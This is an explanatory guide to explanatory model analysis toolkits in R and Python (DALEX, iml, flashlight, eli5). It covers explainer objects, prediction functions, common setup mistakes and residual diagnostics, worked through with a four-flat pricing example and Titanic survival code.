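# Explanatory model analysis toolkits in R and Python: DALEX, flashlight, iml, eli5 and their alternatives

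## What these toolkits do

Explanatory model analysis toolkits are open-source software packages for studying a predictive model after it has been trained. An analyst gives the toolkit the model and some data, and it produces tables and charts that show which variables the model relies on, how its predictions respond to them, why it made a particular prediction, and where it errs. The best known are DALEX (R and Python), iml and flashlight (R), and eli5 (Python).

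### Predictive models and their errors

A predictive model takes some facts about a case and returns a guess at another. The introduction to an online draft of the textbook *Explanatory Model Analysis* lists typical uses such as predicting sales, or predicting the risk of heart disease from a patient's characteristics. Statisticians call the input facts explanatory variables, predictors or covariates, and people in machine learning call them features. The quantity to predict is the outcome. When the outcome is a number, such as income, the problem is regression. When it is a category, such as cat or dog, the online textbook Statlect calls the problem classification. The Harvard data-science textbook at rafalab describes training as running an algorithm on data with known outcomes and then applying the result to cases whose outcomes are not yet known.

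An example with four flats and their prices is small enough to work through by hand. The model has two variables: size s, which is 1 or 3, and central location c, which is 1 in the centre and 0 elsewhere. It predicts the price, in arbitrary units, as f = 2s + 4sc. Each extra unit of size therefore adds 2 to the predicted price outside the centre and 6 inside it.

| Flat (s, c) | Predicted price | Observed price | Residual |
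|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| (3, 0) | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| (3, 1) | 18 | 17 | −1 |

The mean prediction is 8. A residual is the observed outcome minus the predicted outcome. It is 1 for both small flats, which the model prices one unit too low, and −1 for both large flats, which it prices one unit too high. A loss is a single number that measures how wrong the predictions are, and lower is better. One common loss is mean squared error, the average of the squared residuals, which for the four flats is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.

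### Why a good test score is not enough

Analysts normally measure the loss on test data, which was not used in training. A low test loss shows that the predictions are close to the outcomes, but very different formulas can be equally close. Suppose a second model for the four flats is g = 4 + 4sc. Its predictions are 4, 8, 4 and 16, every residual is again 1 or −1, and the mean squared error is again 1. But outside the centre, f predicts 2 for the small flat and 6 for the large one, while g predicts 4 for both. An owner who asked how much an extension would add to the predicted price of a small flat outside the centre would get an answer of 4 from f and 0 from g.

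Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues (2023), in *Performance is not enough*, produced the same situation on a larger scale. They simulated 1,000 observations of three variables, with a correlation of 0.9 between each pair, and an outcome that depends directly only on x1 and x2. They then fitted a linear model, a decision tree, a random forest (an average over many trees) and a neural network. On a separate test set, all four had an R² (the share of the outcome's variance that a model accounts for) of 0.729 and a root mean squared error of 0.354. The tree used only x1. The linear model gave x1 more than three times the coefficient of x2. The forest used all three variables, including x3, which doesn't directly affect the outcome. The neural network used x1 and x2 about equally, and its predictions rose and fell as x3 increased.

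The exact tie is artificial, since the team designed the data and controlled the random seeds to get it, but near ties are common. The statistician Christoph Molnar writes in the *Methods Overview* of his book *Interpretable Machine Learning* that several models often perform similarly but support different interpretations. This is usually called the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four accounts of one murder each fit the events but contradict one another.

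A model can also score well for a reason that has nothing to do with its task. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language to know when to stop tapping its hoof. Molnar's *Introduction* to the same book lists similar cases in machine learning: a whale detector that relied on artefacts in the audio files, an image classifier that used text printed on the pictures, and a wolf-versus-dog classifier that used the snow in the background. None of these flaws lowered the score on the test set. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that test data often contain the same accidental correlations as the training data. Liu and colleagues, cited in *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), classified Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy using only the silent segments of the Pitt corpus,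 a set of clinical speech recordings.

Mikhail Korobov, one of eli5's two authors, worked through a simpler example in a 2017 article for the web-scraping company Zyte. A linear classifier sorted discussion-group messages into atheism, Christianity, computer graphics and medicine, with an accuracy of 0.913. Korobov listed its largest coefficients. Many made sense, such as the one for "doctor" under medicine, but "keith" and "mathew" ranked high for atheism. Mathew had written some of the messages, and his name appeared in their headers and at the end of the text. Messages mentioning him were in both the training and test data, so recognising his name raised the classifier's test score.

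The test may be partly at fault here, since a stricter one might have revealed the problem without any explanation method. *Model Science* (Biecek and Samek, 2025) ranks evaluations by severity and places a random split of one dataset well below a test on data from another period, region or device. Korobov himself proposed keeping each author's messages on one side of the split, but he thought of it only after seeing the names among the coefficients. Somebody has to know which shortcut to test for, and looking at what the model uses is an easy way to find out.

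### Black boxes, and what a toolkit adds

Korobov could read the coefficients because his model was linear, with one coefficient per word and class. Many models can't be read this way. A black-box model is one whose inner workings are unknown or too complex to read, so people study its inputs and outputs instead. The draft *Introduction* puts the point at which a model becomes too complex for most people closer to 10 coefficients than to 100.

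Model-specific methods use the inner structure of one kind of model, such as the coefficients of a linear model or the splits of a tree. Model-agnostic methods need only the model's predictions. They change the inputs, run the model again and summarise how the output changes, so they work as readily on a neural network as on a simple formula, and even on a remote model that an analyst can query but not open. They can also compare models with different structures on the same terms, which model-specific methods seldom allow. They lose some accuracy, because a method that ignores a model's structure can only approximate its behaviour. They also need something to measure. This description assumes a model that takes a fixed list of variables and returns a single number, so it may not cover generators of text or images.

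Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, while a local explanation describes its prediction for one observation. The two can differ sharply. Across the four flats, an extra unit of size adds 4 to the predicted price on average, but it does not add 4 for any individual flat.

A toolkit puts several explanation or diagnostic methods behind one interface. The analyst describes the model once, and each method takes that description as input. Software for most of these methods existed before the toolkits, but it was scattered over many packages. ELI5's *Overview* argues that a toolkit is useful even for models that are easy to interpret. Pairing coefficients with variable names is not hard, but a ready-made function does it immediately, the same formatting code works for several machine-learning libraries, and the package handles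 many small differences between them.

### Six tasks

*Landscape of R packages for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* (Maksymiuk, Gosiewska and Biecek, 2020) sorts the methods into six tasks. Importance, effect profiles and diagnostics each have a global and a local version. The paper's names for the tasks are in italics below, each with a plain-language question about flats.

| | For the whole dataset | For one prediction |
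|---|---|---|
| Importance | *Model parts*: which variables matter most to the model's predictions? | *Predict parts*: how much did size and location each contribute to this flat's price? |
| Effect profiles | *Model profile*: how does the average predicted price change with size? | *Predict profile*: what would the model predict for this flat if it were larger? |
| Diagnostics | *Model diagnostics*: where does the model err, and by how much? | *Predict diagnostics*: does the model err more than usual on flats like this one? |

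Biecek's February 2020 post, *DALEX v 1.0 and the Explanatory Model Analysis*, used local explanation methods, which explain single predictions, on a model of footballers' market values. The model predicted almost 48 million euros for Cristiano Ronaldo. A breakdown of that prediction showed that his ball control raised the value and his age lowered it. The age profile showed that the model sharply lowers its predictions for players over 30. Residuals for players similar to Ronaldo spread much more widely than residuals for players in general, so the prediction may be unreliable, which the breakdown alone would not have shown.

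Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020) argue in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* that any single explanation gives only one perspective and is easy to misread, so analysts should compare complementary explanations. In their user study, people made better decisions, with more confidence, after working through a sequence of explanations than they had with a single one.

Maksymiuk and colleagues disclose that they wrote or co-wrote some of the packages in their survey. Their six task names match function names in DALEX, such as `predict_parts()` and `model_profile()`, so the scheme naturally suits that package. Some methods have no obvious place in the scheme. Molnar's *Methods Overview* includes counterfactual explanations, which find the changes in a case that would produce a desired prediction, and prototypes, which are representative data points, but neither appears among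 the examples for the six tasks. Still, the scheme covers most of what the four packages do, and it helps show gaps among R packages. For example, only one of the 27 in the survey offered diagnostics for a single prediction.

### Where the four packages came from

eli5 is the oldest. Korobov and Konstantin Lopuhin are its authors, and ELI5's changelog dates the first release to 15 September 2016. It grew out of a few lines of Python that printed a linear model's coefficients next to the names of its variables, which Korobov and his colleagues had been copying from project to project. The intended user is a developer debugging a model, often a text classifier, and the package can highlight the words in a document that drove a prediction.

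Przemysław Biecek of the Warsaw University of Technology started DALEX after reviewing tools for complex models for a conference talk in 2017. He recalls in the 2020 post that each tool was useful but worked in its own way. He made the first commit on 18 February 2018, during a research stay in Singapore, and the package reached CRAN, the central archive of R packages, ten days later. Students and doctoral candidates in Warsaw then joined the work. *DALEX* (Biecek, 2018) is written for people who build flexible but opaque models in fields where the law, fairness or users' needs require interpretability. In it, Biecek describes the ability to compare two or more models as the package's distinctive feature.

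iml followed on CRAN on 13 March 2018, less than two weeks after DALEX. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2018), in *iml*, offer model-agnostic methods for any machine-learning model. Its natural users are readers of Molnar's book, to which the documentation refers for an account of each method.

Michael Mayer is the sole author of flashlight, which R Observatory's *flashlight* page lists as first published on 25 August 2019. The package's guide, *Using flashlight* (2021), credits DALEX as the inspiration. The package is meant for fields such as medicine, economics and biology, where a black box is of little use because a model must also explain or validate a theory. To suit these fields, every method accepts case weights, which let some rows count for more than others, and every result can be calculated separately for each subgroup of the data.

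### The phrase "explanatory model analysis"

The phrase "explanatory model analysis" is the title of a 2021 textbook by Biecek and Burzykowski, which has worked examples in R and Python that use DALEX. Biecek was already using the phrase in the 2020 post. It echoes exploratory data analysis, the statistician John Tukey's name for examining a dataset with an open mind, mostly through charts. Baniecki and colleagues explicitly compare these tools for studying models closely to Tukey's tools for studying data.

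The subtitle of *Explanatory Model Analysis* uses three verbs for work on predictive models: "explore, explain, and examine". According to Routledge's page for the book, exploring means extracting the relationships a model has learned, explaining means understanding the key factors behind its decisions, and examining means finding its weaknesses and evaluating its performance. Routledge also calls the lack of such tools the true bottleneck in predictive modelling, which is a bold claim because Biecek and two colleagues had by then counted 27 packages for R alone.

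"Explainable artificial intelligence" (XAI) and "interpretable machine learning" are older terms that largely overlap with "explanatory model analysis". XAI spread through a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, and emphasises the extent to which an algorithm can give reasons for a decision. "Interpretable machine learning" spread through Molnar's book. Maksymiuk and colleagues treat the three terms as mostly interchangeable, and Molnar uses the two older ones for a single field. Their scopes differ slightly, because interpretable machine learning includes models that are readable by design, such as short decision trees, whereas Biecek and Burzykowski concentrate on model-agnostic tools for existing models.

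Biecek wanted another name because, he argued in 2020, neither "interpretability" nor "explainability" has a precise mathematical definition, and without one it is easy to slip into wishful thinking. He proposed gradual exploration instead, in which each step adds some understanding of the model, though an analyst may well finish with more doubts about it than at the start. More recently, Biecek and Samek have proposed a wider discipline, "Model Science", with large general-purpose AI models in mind. Its four pillars are explanation, verification, control and interface design.

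## Connecting a model to a toolkit

All six tasks begin with the same step. The analyst builds an explainer object, a wrapper that holds the model, some data, the observed outcomes and a prediction function, and then passes that object to each explanation function. DALEX accepts an ordinary R function as a model, so the four flats take only a few lines:

```r
library(DALEX)
flats <- data.frame(s = c(1, 1, 3, 3), c = c(0, 1, 0, 1))
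price <- c(3, 7, 5, 17)
f <- function(x) 2 * x$s + 4 * x$s * x$c
flat_explainer <- explain(f, data = flats, y = price, label = "flats")
```

The call immediately runs the model on the data and prints a short report. For the flats, the minimum, mean and maximum are 2, 8 and 18 for the predictions and −1, 0 and 1 for the residuals. These match the table worked out by hand earlier, so the model is connected correctly.

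### Why a prediction function is needed

Model-agnostic methods need the model's predictions as one number per row, but modelling libraries return them in different forms. R's `predict()` returns a numeric vector for a linear model, but for a classifier it may return class labels, a single probability, or a matrix with one column per class. Libraries also differ in the input they accept. For example, xgboost and lightgbm accept only numeric matrices. A prediction function handles these differences by taking the model and new data and returning one number per row.

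The R package ranger, a fast implementation of random forests, is a good example. DALEX includes data on the 2,207 people aboard the Titanic, with an outcome `survived` that is 1 for survivors and 0 for the rest. Suppose the analyst has split these rows into `train` and `test`:

```r
train$survived <- factor(train$survived)
forest <- ranger::ranger(survived ~ ., data = train, probability = TRUE)
predict(forest, test)$predictions
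```

The last line gives a matrix with one row per person. The first column is the probability of class 0 (died) and the second is the probability of class 1 (survived), so a row might read 0.8 and 0.2. An explanation of survival needs the second column alone, and a short function picks it out:

```r
p_survived <- function(model, newdata) {
  predict(model, newdata)$predictions[, "1"]
}
```

DALEX users can often skip writing a prediction function. The package manual, *moDel Agnostic Language for Exploration and eXplanation* (Biecek, 2026), lists eleven kinds of R model, including ranger, for which DALEX has a ready-made one. The source code in *Wrap Various Predict Functions* shows that for a two-class ranger model the function takes the second column, as `p_survived` does. It also rebuilds the matrix when the new data have only one row, because ranger may then return a plain vector. A hand-written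 function may need to do the same.

### The same forest in each package

With `p_survived` in hand, the three R calls look much alike:

```r
x_test <- test[, names(test) != "survived"]

in_dalex <- DALEX::explain(forest, data = x_test, y = test$survived,
                           predict_function = p_survived, label = "forest")

in_flashlight <- flashlight::flashlight(
  model = forest, data = test, y = "survived",
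  predict_function = p_survived, label = "forest",
  metrics = list(logloss = MetricsWeighted::logLoss))

in_iml <- iml::Predictor$new(forest, data = test, y = "survived",
                             predict.function = p_survived)
```

Writing `DALEX::explain()` in full is a sensible habit, because the popular data-handling package dplyr has an `explain()` of its own. The Python package, dalex, has an `Explainer` object with the same role. Here it wraps a random forest from scikit-learn, Python's standard machine-learning library:

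```python
import dalex as dx

in_python = dx.Explainer(py_forest, X_test, y_test, label="forest",
    predict_function=lambda m, d: m.predict_proba(d)[:, 1])
```

Python counts columns from zero, so `[:, 1]` is again the second column.

| | DALEX and dalex | flashlight | iml |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | `model` | `model`, which the call must name | `model` |
| Data | `data`, without the outcome column | `data`, with the outcome column | `data`, with or without it |
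| Observed outcome | `y`, the values | `y`, the column's name | `y`, the column's name (preferred) or the values |
| Prediction function | `predict_function` | `predict_function` | `predict.function` |
| Label | `label`, optional | `label`, required | none |
| Case weights | `weights`, the values | `w`, the column's name | none |
| Loss | chosen later, in `model_parts()` | `metrics` | chosen later, in `FeatureImp$new()` |

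The toolkit runs the model on the rows in `data`. It needs the observed outcomes only for residuals and losses, so it can compute an effect curve without them. The label identifies the model on charts, which matters when a chart shows more than one model.

Only flashlight stores the loss in the object. R's DALEX defaults to root mean squared error for regression, cross-entropy for classification with more than two classes, and one minus the AUC for two classes. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

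DALEX's optional `residual_function` argument lets analysts define residuals as something other than a plain difference. Setting both `verbose` and `precalculate` to `FALSE` skips the initial run through the data, which saves time on a slow model. In iml, `type` is passed directly to the model's `predict()`, and `batch.size` limits how many rows go to the model at once (1,000 by default). In flashlight, `by` names a column used to split every result into groups.

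### eli5 works without a wrapper

eli5 takes a different approach. The analyst passes the model directly, as in `eli5.show_weights(clf)` for the whole model or `eli5.show_prediction(clf, doc)` for one case. The function looks up the type of the estimator and calls code written for that type. For a scikit-learn `LogisticRegression`, for example, it runs a function that reads the coefficients of linear classifiers. There is no prediction function to get wrong, and the numbers come from the model itself.

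ELI5 also separates an explanation from its formatting. `explain_weights()` and `explain_prediction()` return an `Explanation` object, and a second set of functions turns it into HTML, plain text, JSON, an image or a pandas table. A developer can use this to show the same explanation in a console and a web dashboard. In a notebook, the two `show_` functions do both steps at once.

This design requires separate code for each type of model, and for models without it, eli5 offers only a few black-box methods, such as permutation importance. It also makes results harder to compare, because a linear model gives coefficients and a forest gives importance scores, which should not be plotted on the same axis. If a vectorizer turned text into numbers before training, the analyst still has to pass the vectorizer to eli5 to see words instead of column numbers.

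### Four choices to make at this step

If the analyst supplies no data, DALEX and iml try to recover the training data from the model, which is convenient but often a poor choice. A random forest can come close to memorising its training rows, so any loss measured on them is too low, and variable rankings based on that loss will count memorised noise as importance. Held-out data avoids this, and *Using flashlight* also recommends taking reference data from the validation set. Effect curves do not use the outcomes, so this affects them less, but they still average over whichever rows the object contains. In DALEX, `update_data()` replaces the data in an existing explainer.

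**Probability or log-odds.** Many classifiers work internally with log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability. A logistic regression is a sum on the log-odds scale, so a given change in one variable adds the same amount for every observation. The resulting change in probability depends on the starting value. Adding 1 to log-odds of 0 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but adding 1 to log-odds of 3 raises it only from 0.95 to 0.98. Log-odds show the structure of such a model more clearly, but probabilities are much easier to explain to other people.

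For a logistic regression fitted with R's `glm()`, DALEX returns probabilities by default, while flashlight returns log-odds unless the analyst writes a prediction function that asks for the response scale. flashlight also has an argument, `linkinv`, for a transformation that it applies after the prediction function. According to *Shed Light on Black Box Machine Learning Models* (Mayer, 2025), effect profiles use this transformation by default, but permutation importance and the breakdown of single predictions do not. The same flashlight object can therefore produce a curve in probabilities and contributions in log-odds. Putting the transformation inside the prediction function keeps all results on one scale.

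With two classes, DALEX treats the second column of predictions as the positive class unless the analyst sets `predict_function_target_column` to another column's name or number. With three or more classes, the same argument turns the problem into one class against all the others. The argument works only with the built-in prediction functions. A hand-written function like `p_survived` ignores it, but the report still prints "OK" beside the chosen column. In iml the argument is `class`. According to the source code, *Predictor object*, iml stops with an error if no column has the given name, so choosing a column by name is safer than by number. If the analyst leaves `class` out, iml explains every class. flashlight handles only numeric and two-class outcomes, according to RDocumentation.

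**Case weights.** Weights matter, for example, in a survey that undersampled one group. Suppose the large central flat stands for five flats in the city and each of the others for one. The mean predicted price is then (2 + 6 + 6 + 5 × 18) / 8 = 13, compared with 8 without weights. Maksymiuk and colleagues called weights flashlight's biggest advantage and found them in no other package they covered. In flashlight, any custom metric must accept them as its third argument. DALEX's `explain()` also takes weights, but warns that some explanations do not handle them. Python's dalex uses them in the loss when it calculates importance. iml's `Predictor` does not accept weights, so its users would first have to resample the rows in proportion to them.

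### Which modelling libraries connect easily

Maksymiuk and colleagues also graded how well each package works with seven modelling frameworks, using three grades. A framework connects directly if the analyst only has to supply the model, and partially if the analyst must write a prediction function. The lowest grade covers cases that take more effort, such as setting up a link between R and Python by hand.

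| | mlr, mlr3, parsnip, caret (R) | keras, scikit-learn (Python) | h2o (Java) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALEX | two directly, two with a function | more effort | with a function |
| iml | two directly, two with a function | more effort | with a function |
| flashlight | all four with a function | more effort | with a function |
| DALEXtra | directly | directly | directly |
| eli5 | no | directly | no |

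Only DALEXtra, an add-on to DALEX, and modelStudio, which builds interactive reports, connected directly to all seven. Biecek co-wrote both packages and the survey, but the result is plausible because DALEXtra's main purpose is to connect to other frameworks. The middle grade is also a minor drawback for an R model, since it usually means writing two or three lines of code, like `p_survived`.

Some of the table is out of date. *Using flashlight* now lists caret and mlr3 among the frameworks that work with the default `predict()`, although a caret classifier returns labels unless the analyst asks for probabilities. By contrast, eli5 in practice no longer works with current Keras models, because it explains Keras image classifiers only with TensorFlow 1.x, which requires eli5 0.13 or earlier and an old version of Python.

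### DALEXtra's bridges

DALEXtra has one function per framework, and each returns an ordinary DALEX explainer. *Extension for 'DALEX' Package* (Maksymiuk, Biecek and Baniecki, 2026) describes functions for scikit-learn, keras, h2o, mlr, mlr3, tidymodels and xgboost. DALEXtra can also write a report that compares a current model with its challengers.

The two functions for Python models, `explain_scikitlearn()` and `explain_keras()`, take the path to a pickle file, Python's format for saving an object to disk. R then loads the model and runs it through the package reticulate. The hard part in practice is matching the versions of Python and its libraries to those that created the file. The analyst can point the function to an existing Python environment or give it a `.yml` file that lists the required packages, which it uses to rebuild the environment. A `.yml` file from another operating system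 may include build suffixes for builds that don't exist on the new machine, and the manual's remedy is to delete those suffixes by hand. If the explainer was already built in Python, `dalex_load_explainer()` loads the whole object into R.

h2o runs its models in a separate Java process, so the analyst has to start that process first. `explain_h2o()` then converts each data frame to h2o's own format. For mlr3, a classifier has to be trained with `predict_type = "prob"`, or there are no probabilities to read.

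A tidymodels workflow holds both the model and the steps that prepare its data, such as rescaling the Titanic fares. DALEXtra passes raw data to the whole workflow, so an effect curve for the fare has pounds on its axis. If the analyst had extracted the model alone, the axis would show standard deviations.

The xgboost bridge needs the most upkeep. Its prediction function, documented in *Wrapper over the predict function*, raises an error if the model's objective produces raw log-odds or hard labels, with an instruction to train with `binary:logistic` instead. The xgboost package has since changed its R interface, and DALEXtra 2.3.1, released on 14 January 2026 according to ModelOriented's *NEWS* (2026), adapts to the new one. That was the first DALEXtra release since May 2023, so anyone who upgrades xgboost should upgrade DALEXtra too.

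### Common mistakes and how they show

Most mistakes at this step do not stop the software. *Create Model Explainer*, the source code of DALEX's `explain()`, shows that the function prints a warning when the prediction function fails or when `y` has the wrong length, but still creates the explainer and ends with a success message. The printed output also lists every default the analyst has accepted. In a log from win-builder (2025), a service that tests R packages, the label, prediction function and choice of class column for a ranger model are all marked as defaults.

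| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Wrong class column | AUC below 0.5; curves fall where they should rise |
| Class labels instead of probabilities | DALEX reports a factor; if the labels are numbers, every prediction is 0 or 1 and individual profiles jump between them |
| Log-odds where probabilities belong | Predictions below 0 or above 1 |
| Outcome coded as 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1 | No residual is negative, and their mean is about 1 |
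| Outcomes in a different order from the data | No warning; the loss is far worse than the model's known test score |
| Outcome column left in the data | The outcome appears in the importance chart, usually with an importance of zero |
| Training data instead of held-out data | The loss is much better than the known test score |

Choosing the wrong class column is the most harmful mistake, because the charts still look reasonable. If the prediction function returns the probability of dying, every effect on survival is reversed, so being a woman or holding a first-class ticket seems to lower the chance of survival. An AUC of 0.83 becomes 0.17. Permutation importance becomes negative for the variables that matter most, because shuffling them moves the AUC back up towards 0.5. About a third of the people on the Titanic survived, so a mean prediction near two thirds would reveal the mistake,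 but the mean doesn't help when the two classes are equally common. Even DALEXtra's own function for mlr3 classifiers returned the wrong column of probabilities until version 0.2.1 corrected it in March 2020.

The outcome is easy to miscode because it should be a factor when training a ranger classifier but the numbers 0 and 1 when explaining a two-class model with DALEX. In R, `as.numeric()` turns a factor with levels 0 and 1 into the numbers 1 and 2, and DALEX gives no warning because the result is numeric and has two values. Converting to text first, with `as.numeric(as.character(y))`, gives the right numbers. For three or more classes, `y` must be a factor in DALEX too.

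A ready-made function can also explain a slightly different model from the one in use. `cv.glmnet()` fits a penalised linear model at many penalty strengths and uses cross-validation to choose one. DALEX's function for these models uses the last strength in the sequence, normally the weakest penalty, instead of the one that cross-validation chose. The report gives no sign of the mismatch, but comparing the outputs of the explainer's prediction function and the model's usual `predict()` on the same few rows can reveal it. This check takes a minute and is worth doing for any model.

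## Checking a model's errors with residuals

An explainer can pass on a model's predictions correctly even when those predictions are poor. An explanation describes the model, mistakes included, so it helps to check how large the errors are before explaining the model. For the four flats, the formula adds 2 to the predicted price for each extra unit of size outside the centre. The observed prices there are 3 for size 1 and 5 for size 3, a rise of only 1 per unit. An effect curve for f would correctly show the formula's slope of 2, but that is twice the slope in the observed prices, and the chart would not show the difference.

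Explanations can also reveal errors, as the names among Korobov's coefficients did, so in practice analysts alternate between explanations and residuals. Starting with the residuals takes little extra work, though, because a DALEX explainer normally stores them already.

### Raw, absolute and standardised residuals

The residuals used so far are raw residuals, r = y − ŷ, where y is the observed value and ŷ is the prediction. *Model Performance Measures*, an early draft of a chapter of *Explanatory Model Analysis*, uses ŷ − y instead, which turns every residual plot upside down, so it helps to check the convention before reading a plot. The absolute residual, |r|, keeps the size of the error but not its direction.

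A standardised residual is the raw residual divided by an estimate of its standard deviation. The textbook chapter *Residuals* recommends standardising to judge errors against an objective standard instead of on the scale of the outcome. If the residuals are roughly normal, only about one in 370 lies more than 3 standard deviations from zero, whether the outcome is in euros or kilograms.

When the outcome is a count, an error of a given size matters more if the prediction is small. The Pearson residual therefore divides each error by the square root of the prediction, instead of using the same divisor for every row. An error of 5 gives a Pearson residual of 2.5 when the model predicted 4, and 0.5 when it predicted 100.

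The usual losses for numeric outcomes each summarise the residuals in one number. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the mean squared error, so it is in the units of the outcome. The median absolute residual is less sensitive to a few huge errors. R² compares the mean squared error with that of a baseline that always predicts the average. For the four flats, the RMSE and the median absolute residual are both 1. The baseline always predicts 8 and has a mean squared error of 29, so R² is 1 − 1/29, or about 0.97. Despite these excellent scores and a mean residual of 0, f underprices both small flats and overprices both large ones.

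### Yes/no outcomes and classes

With a yes/no outcome, y is 1 or 0 and the model predicts a probability p, so the raw residual is either 1 − p or −p. If a model gives a Titanic passenger a 0.3 chance of survival, the residual is 0.7 if the passenger lived and −0.3 if not. Neither value shows that the model is wrong. Among ten passengers whose true chance is 0.3, about three survive, and if exactly three do, the ten residuals sum to zero (3 × 0.7 − 7 × 0.3 = 0). A plot of these residuals against the predictions always consists of two parallel falling lines, one for survivors and one for the dead, whether the model is good or bad. The residuals become informative when averaged over many people with similar predictions.

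Squaring the residual doesn't help much, because *Model Performance Measures* points out that the penalty for one prediction can never exceed 1. If a passenger survives, predicted survival probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 give squared errors of 0.980 and 0.998, although the second probability is ten times smaller. The log loss, which is −ln(p) for a survivor and −ln(1 − p) for a victim, is 4.6 for the first prediction and 6.9 for the second.

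A Pearson residual also separates mild from severe surprises. Here the divisor is the square root of p(1 − p), so a survivor with a predicted chance of 0.5 gets a residual of 1, and one with a predicted chance of 0.01 gets 9.9. DALEX will use it if the analyst passes this function to `explain()` as `residual_function`:

```r
pearson <- function(model, data, y, predict_function) {
  p <- predict_function(model, data)
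  (y - p) / sqrt(p * (1 - p))
}
```

Random forests can predict a probability p of exactly 0 or 1, which makes the divisor zero, so the analyst may need to limit p to a range such as 0.001 to 0.999.

With three or more classes, the prediction is a row of probabilities and the outcome is a class name, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. DALEX's source file *R/explain.R* instead defines the residual as one minus the predicted probability of the true class. In the example from R-bloggers' *What’s new in DALEX and DALEXtra* (2020), the true class is "ok", the model gives it a probability of 0.6, and the residual is 0.4. With two classes this formula would give |y − p|, so the multiclass residual is an absolute residual. It is never negative, its mean is not expected to be zero, and it cannot show whether the model predicts a class too often or too rarely. Checking that requires explaining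 one class against the rest.

ModelOriented's *Data for HR example* computes residuals for a ranger forest that classifies 7,847 simulated employees as fired, ok or promoted. The median residual is 0.23, nine in ten are below 0.59, and the largest is 0.92. A model that gave each class a probability of one third would have a residual of 0.67 on every row. The forest does much better than that, but the example uses its training rows, so the residuals understate its error on new data. DALEX also prints a cross-entropy of 2,930.6 for this model. This is a sum over all rows, about 0.37 per employee, so it can't be compared between datasets of different sizes.

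### Residuals against predictions

The usual first plot has predictions on the horizontal axis and residuals on the vertical. Ideally, the points form a shapeless band of constant width around zero. The R-bloggers guide to *auditor*, an R package for residual analysis, explains that the average residual should be 0 whatever the prediction, so any structure suggests a problem with the model.

| Pattern | Usual meaning |
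|---|---|
| A curve, such as a parabola | The model missed a non-linear effect |
| A falling trend | Predictions are too extreme: the high ones are too high and the low ones too low |
| A rising trend | Predictions are too cautious and bunch around the average |
| A funnel | Errors grow with the prediction, so one margin of error won't suit every case |
| Separate bands | The model lacks a yes/no or categorical variable |
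| A few isolated points | Data errors or unusual cases |

For the four flats, the residual is 1 at a prediction of 2, 1 and −1 at the two predictions of 6, and −1 at a prediction of 18. The residuals tend to fall as the predicted price rises, so f's predictions are too spread out.

Inferential Thinking's *Numerical Diagnostics* explains that the residual plot of a fitted regression line shows no overall upward or downward trend, whether the fit is good or bad. This follows from the arithmetic of least squares and holds for the rows used to fit the line. A flat trend on training data is therefore no evidence of a good fit, though a curve is still evidence of a poor one. On test data, a trend can appear and is informative.

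How much a funnel in the residual plot matters depends on the model's purpose. R-bloggers (2025) uses the rents of about 3,000 Munich flats to argue that statistical inference and prediction need different diagnostics. Standard errors and p-values from a linear model usually assume residuals of constant spread and, in small samples, a roughly normal shape. University of Virginia Library's *Understanding Diagnostic Plots for Linear Regression Analysis* recommends checking the shape with a Q-Q plot, which compares the residuals with a normal distribution and should give a straight line. An analyst who only wants good predictions from a forest can mostly skip that plot. R4DS's *Random Forest*, part of a reading group's notes on *Explanatory Model Analysis*, similarly calls uneven spread worrying in a linear regression but perhaps less of a concern in a forest.

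### Observed against predicted

Plotting the observed outcomes against the predictions shows the same errors in the original units. With a perfect model, every point lies on the diagonal. This is the easiest residual plot to show people outside the field, but small errors are harder to see because the range of the outcome sets the scale.

In a plot of predictions and observed outcomes, the average of the points should follow the diagonal if predictions are on the horizontal axis. If observed outcomes are there instead, it should not, even for a very good model. Suppose a model predicts the exact average price for each kind of flat, and luck moves each sale a little up or down. The most expensive sales will include more than their share of lucky ones, so their residuals will be positive on average, and the cheapest sales will have negative ones. Even if the average residual is zero at every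 prediction, the slope of the residuals against the observed outcomes is 1 − R². With an R² of 0.9, a flat that sold for 2,000 euros above the average would have an expected residual of 200 euros, even though the model has no fault.

People often plot residuals against observed outcomes and read the chart as proof that the model underpredicts high values. Plotting the same residuals against the predictions is a quick way to check whether it does.

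### Residuals against each variable

A pattern in the residuals plotted against the predictions shows that something is wrong, and plots of residuals against single variables help to locate the problem. *Model Checking and Diagnostics*, a chapter of online course notes, suggests these single-variable plots for finding which predictor causes a non-linearity. R4DS's *Residual-Diagnostics Plots* says that systematic patterns arise when the model omits a variable or includes one in the wrong functional form. Plotting residuals against columns that the model doesn't use, such as the date of sale, can reveal an omitted variable.

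For the flats, the plot against location has one residual of 1 and one of −1 on each side, so it shows no problem with location. In the plot against size, both small flats have a residual of 1 and both large flats have −1. All four residuals equal 2 − s, so f overstates the effect of size by 1 per unit. Adding 2 − s to the formula gives 2 + s + 4sc, which reproduces all four observed prices exactly. Real residuals contain noise and never all reach zero like this. A correction taken from a plot also needs a test on new data, because the analyst has used these rows to build the model.

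### The distribution of absolute residuals

Two models can have the same RMSE even if one is moderately wrong about everything and the other is nearly right about most cases but far off on a few. DALEX's default performance chart shows this difference with a falling curve that gives, for each size of error, the share of observations with a larger absolute residual. A curve closer to the bottom left is better. If the curves of two models cross, one model has the smaller typical error and the other has fewer very large ones, and the analyst has to decide which matters more for the job.

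A boxplot of the absolute residuals gives a rougher view of the same thing. An RMSE far above the median shows that a few cases cause much of the squared error. The absolute residuals can also be plotted against the predictions. According to R4DS, the trend should be horizontal if the spread is constant. In the four-flat example, all the absolute residuals are 1, so none of these charts would reveal a problem.

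### Calibration by group

A model is calibrated for a group if its average prediction equals the group's average outcome, that is, if the group's mean residual is zero.

| Group of flats | Mean predicted | Mean observed | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Large | 12 | 11 | −1 |
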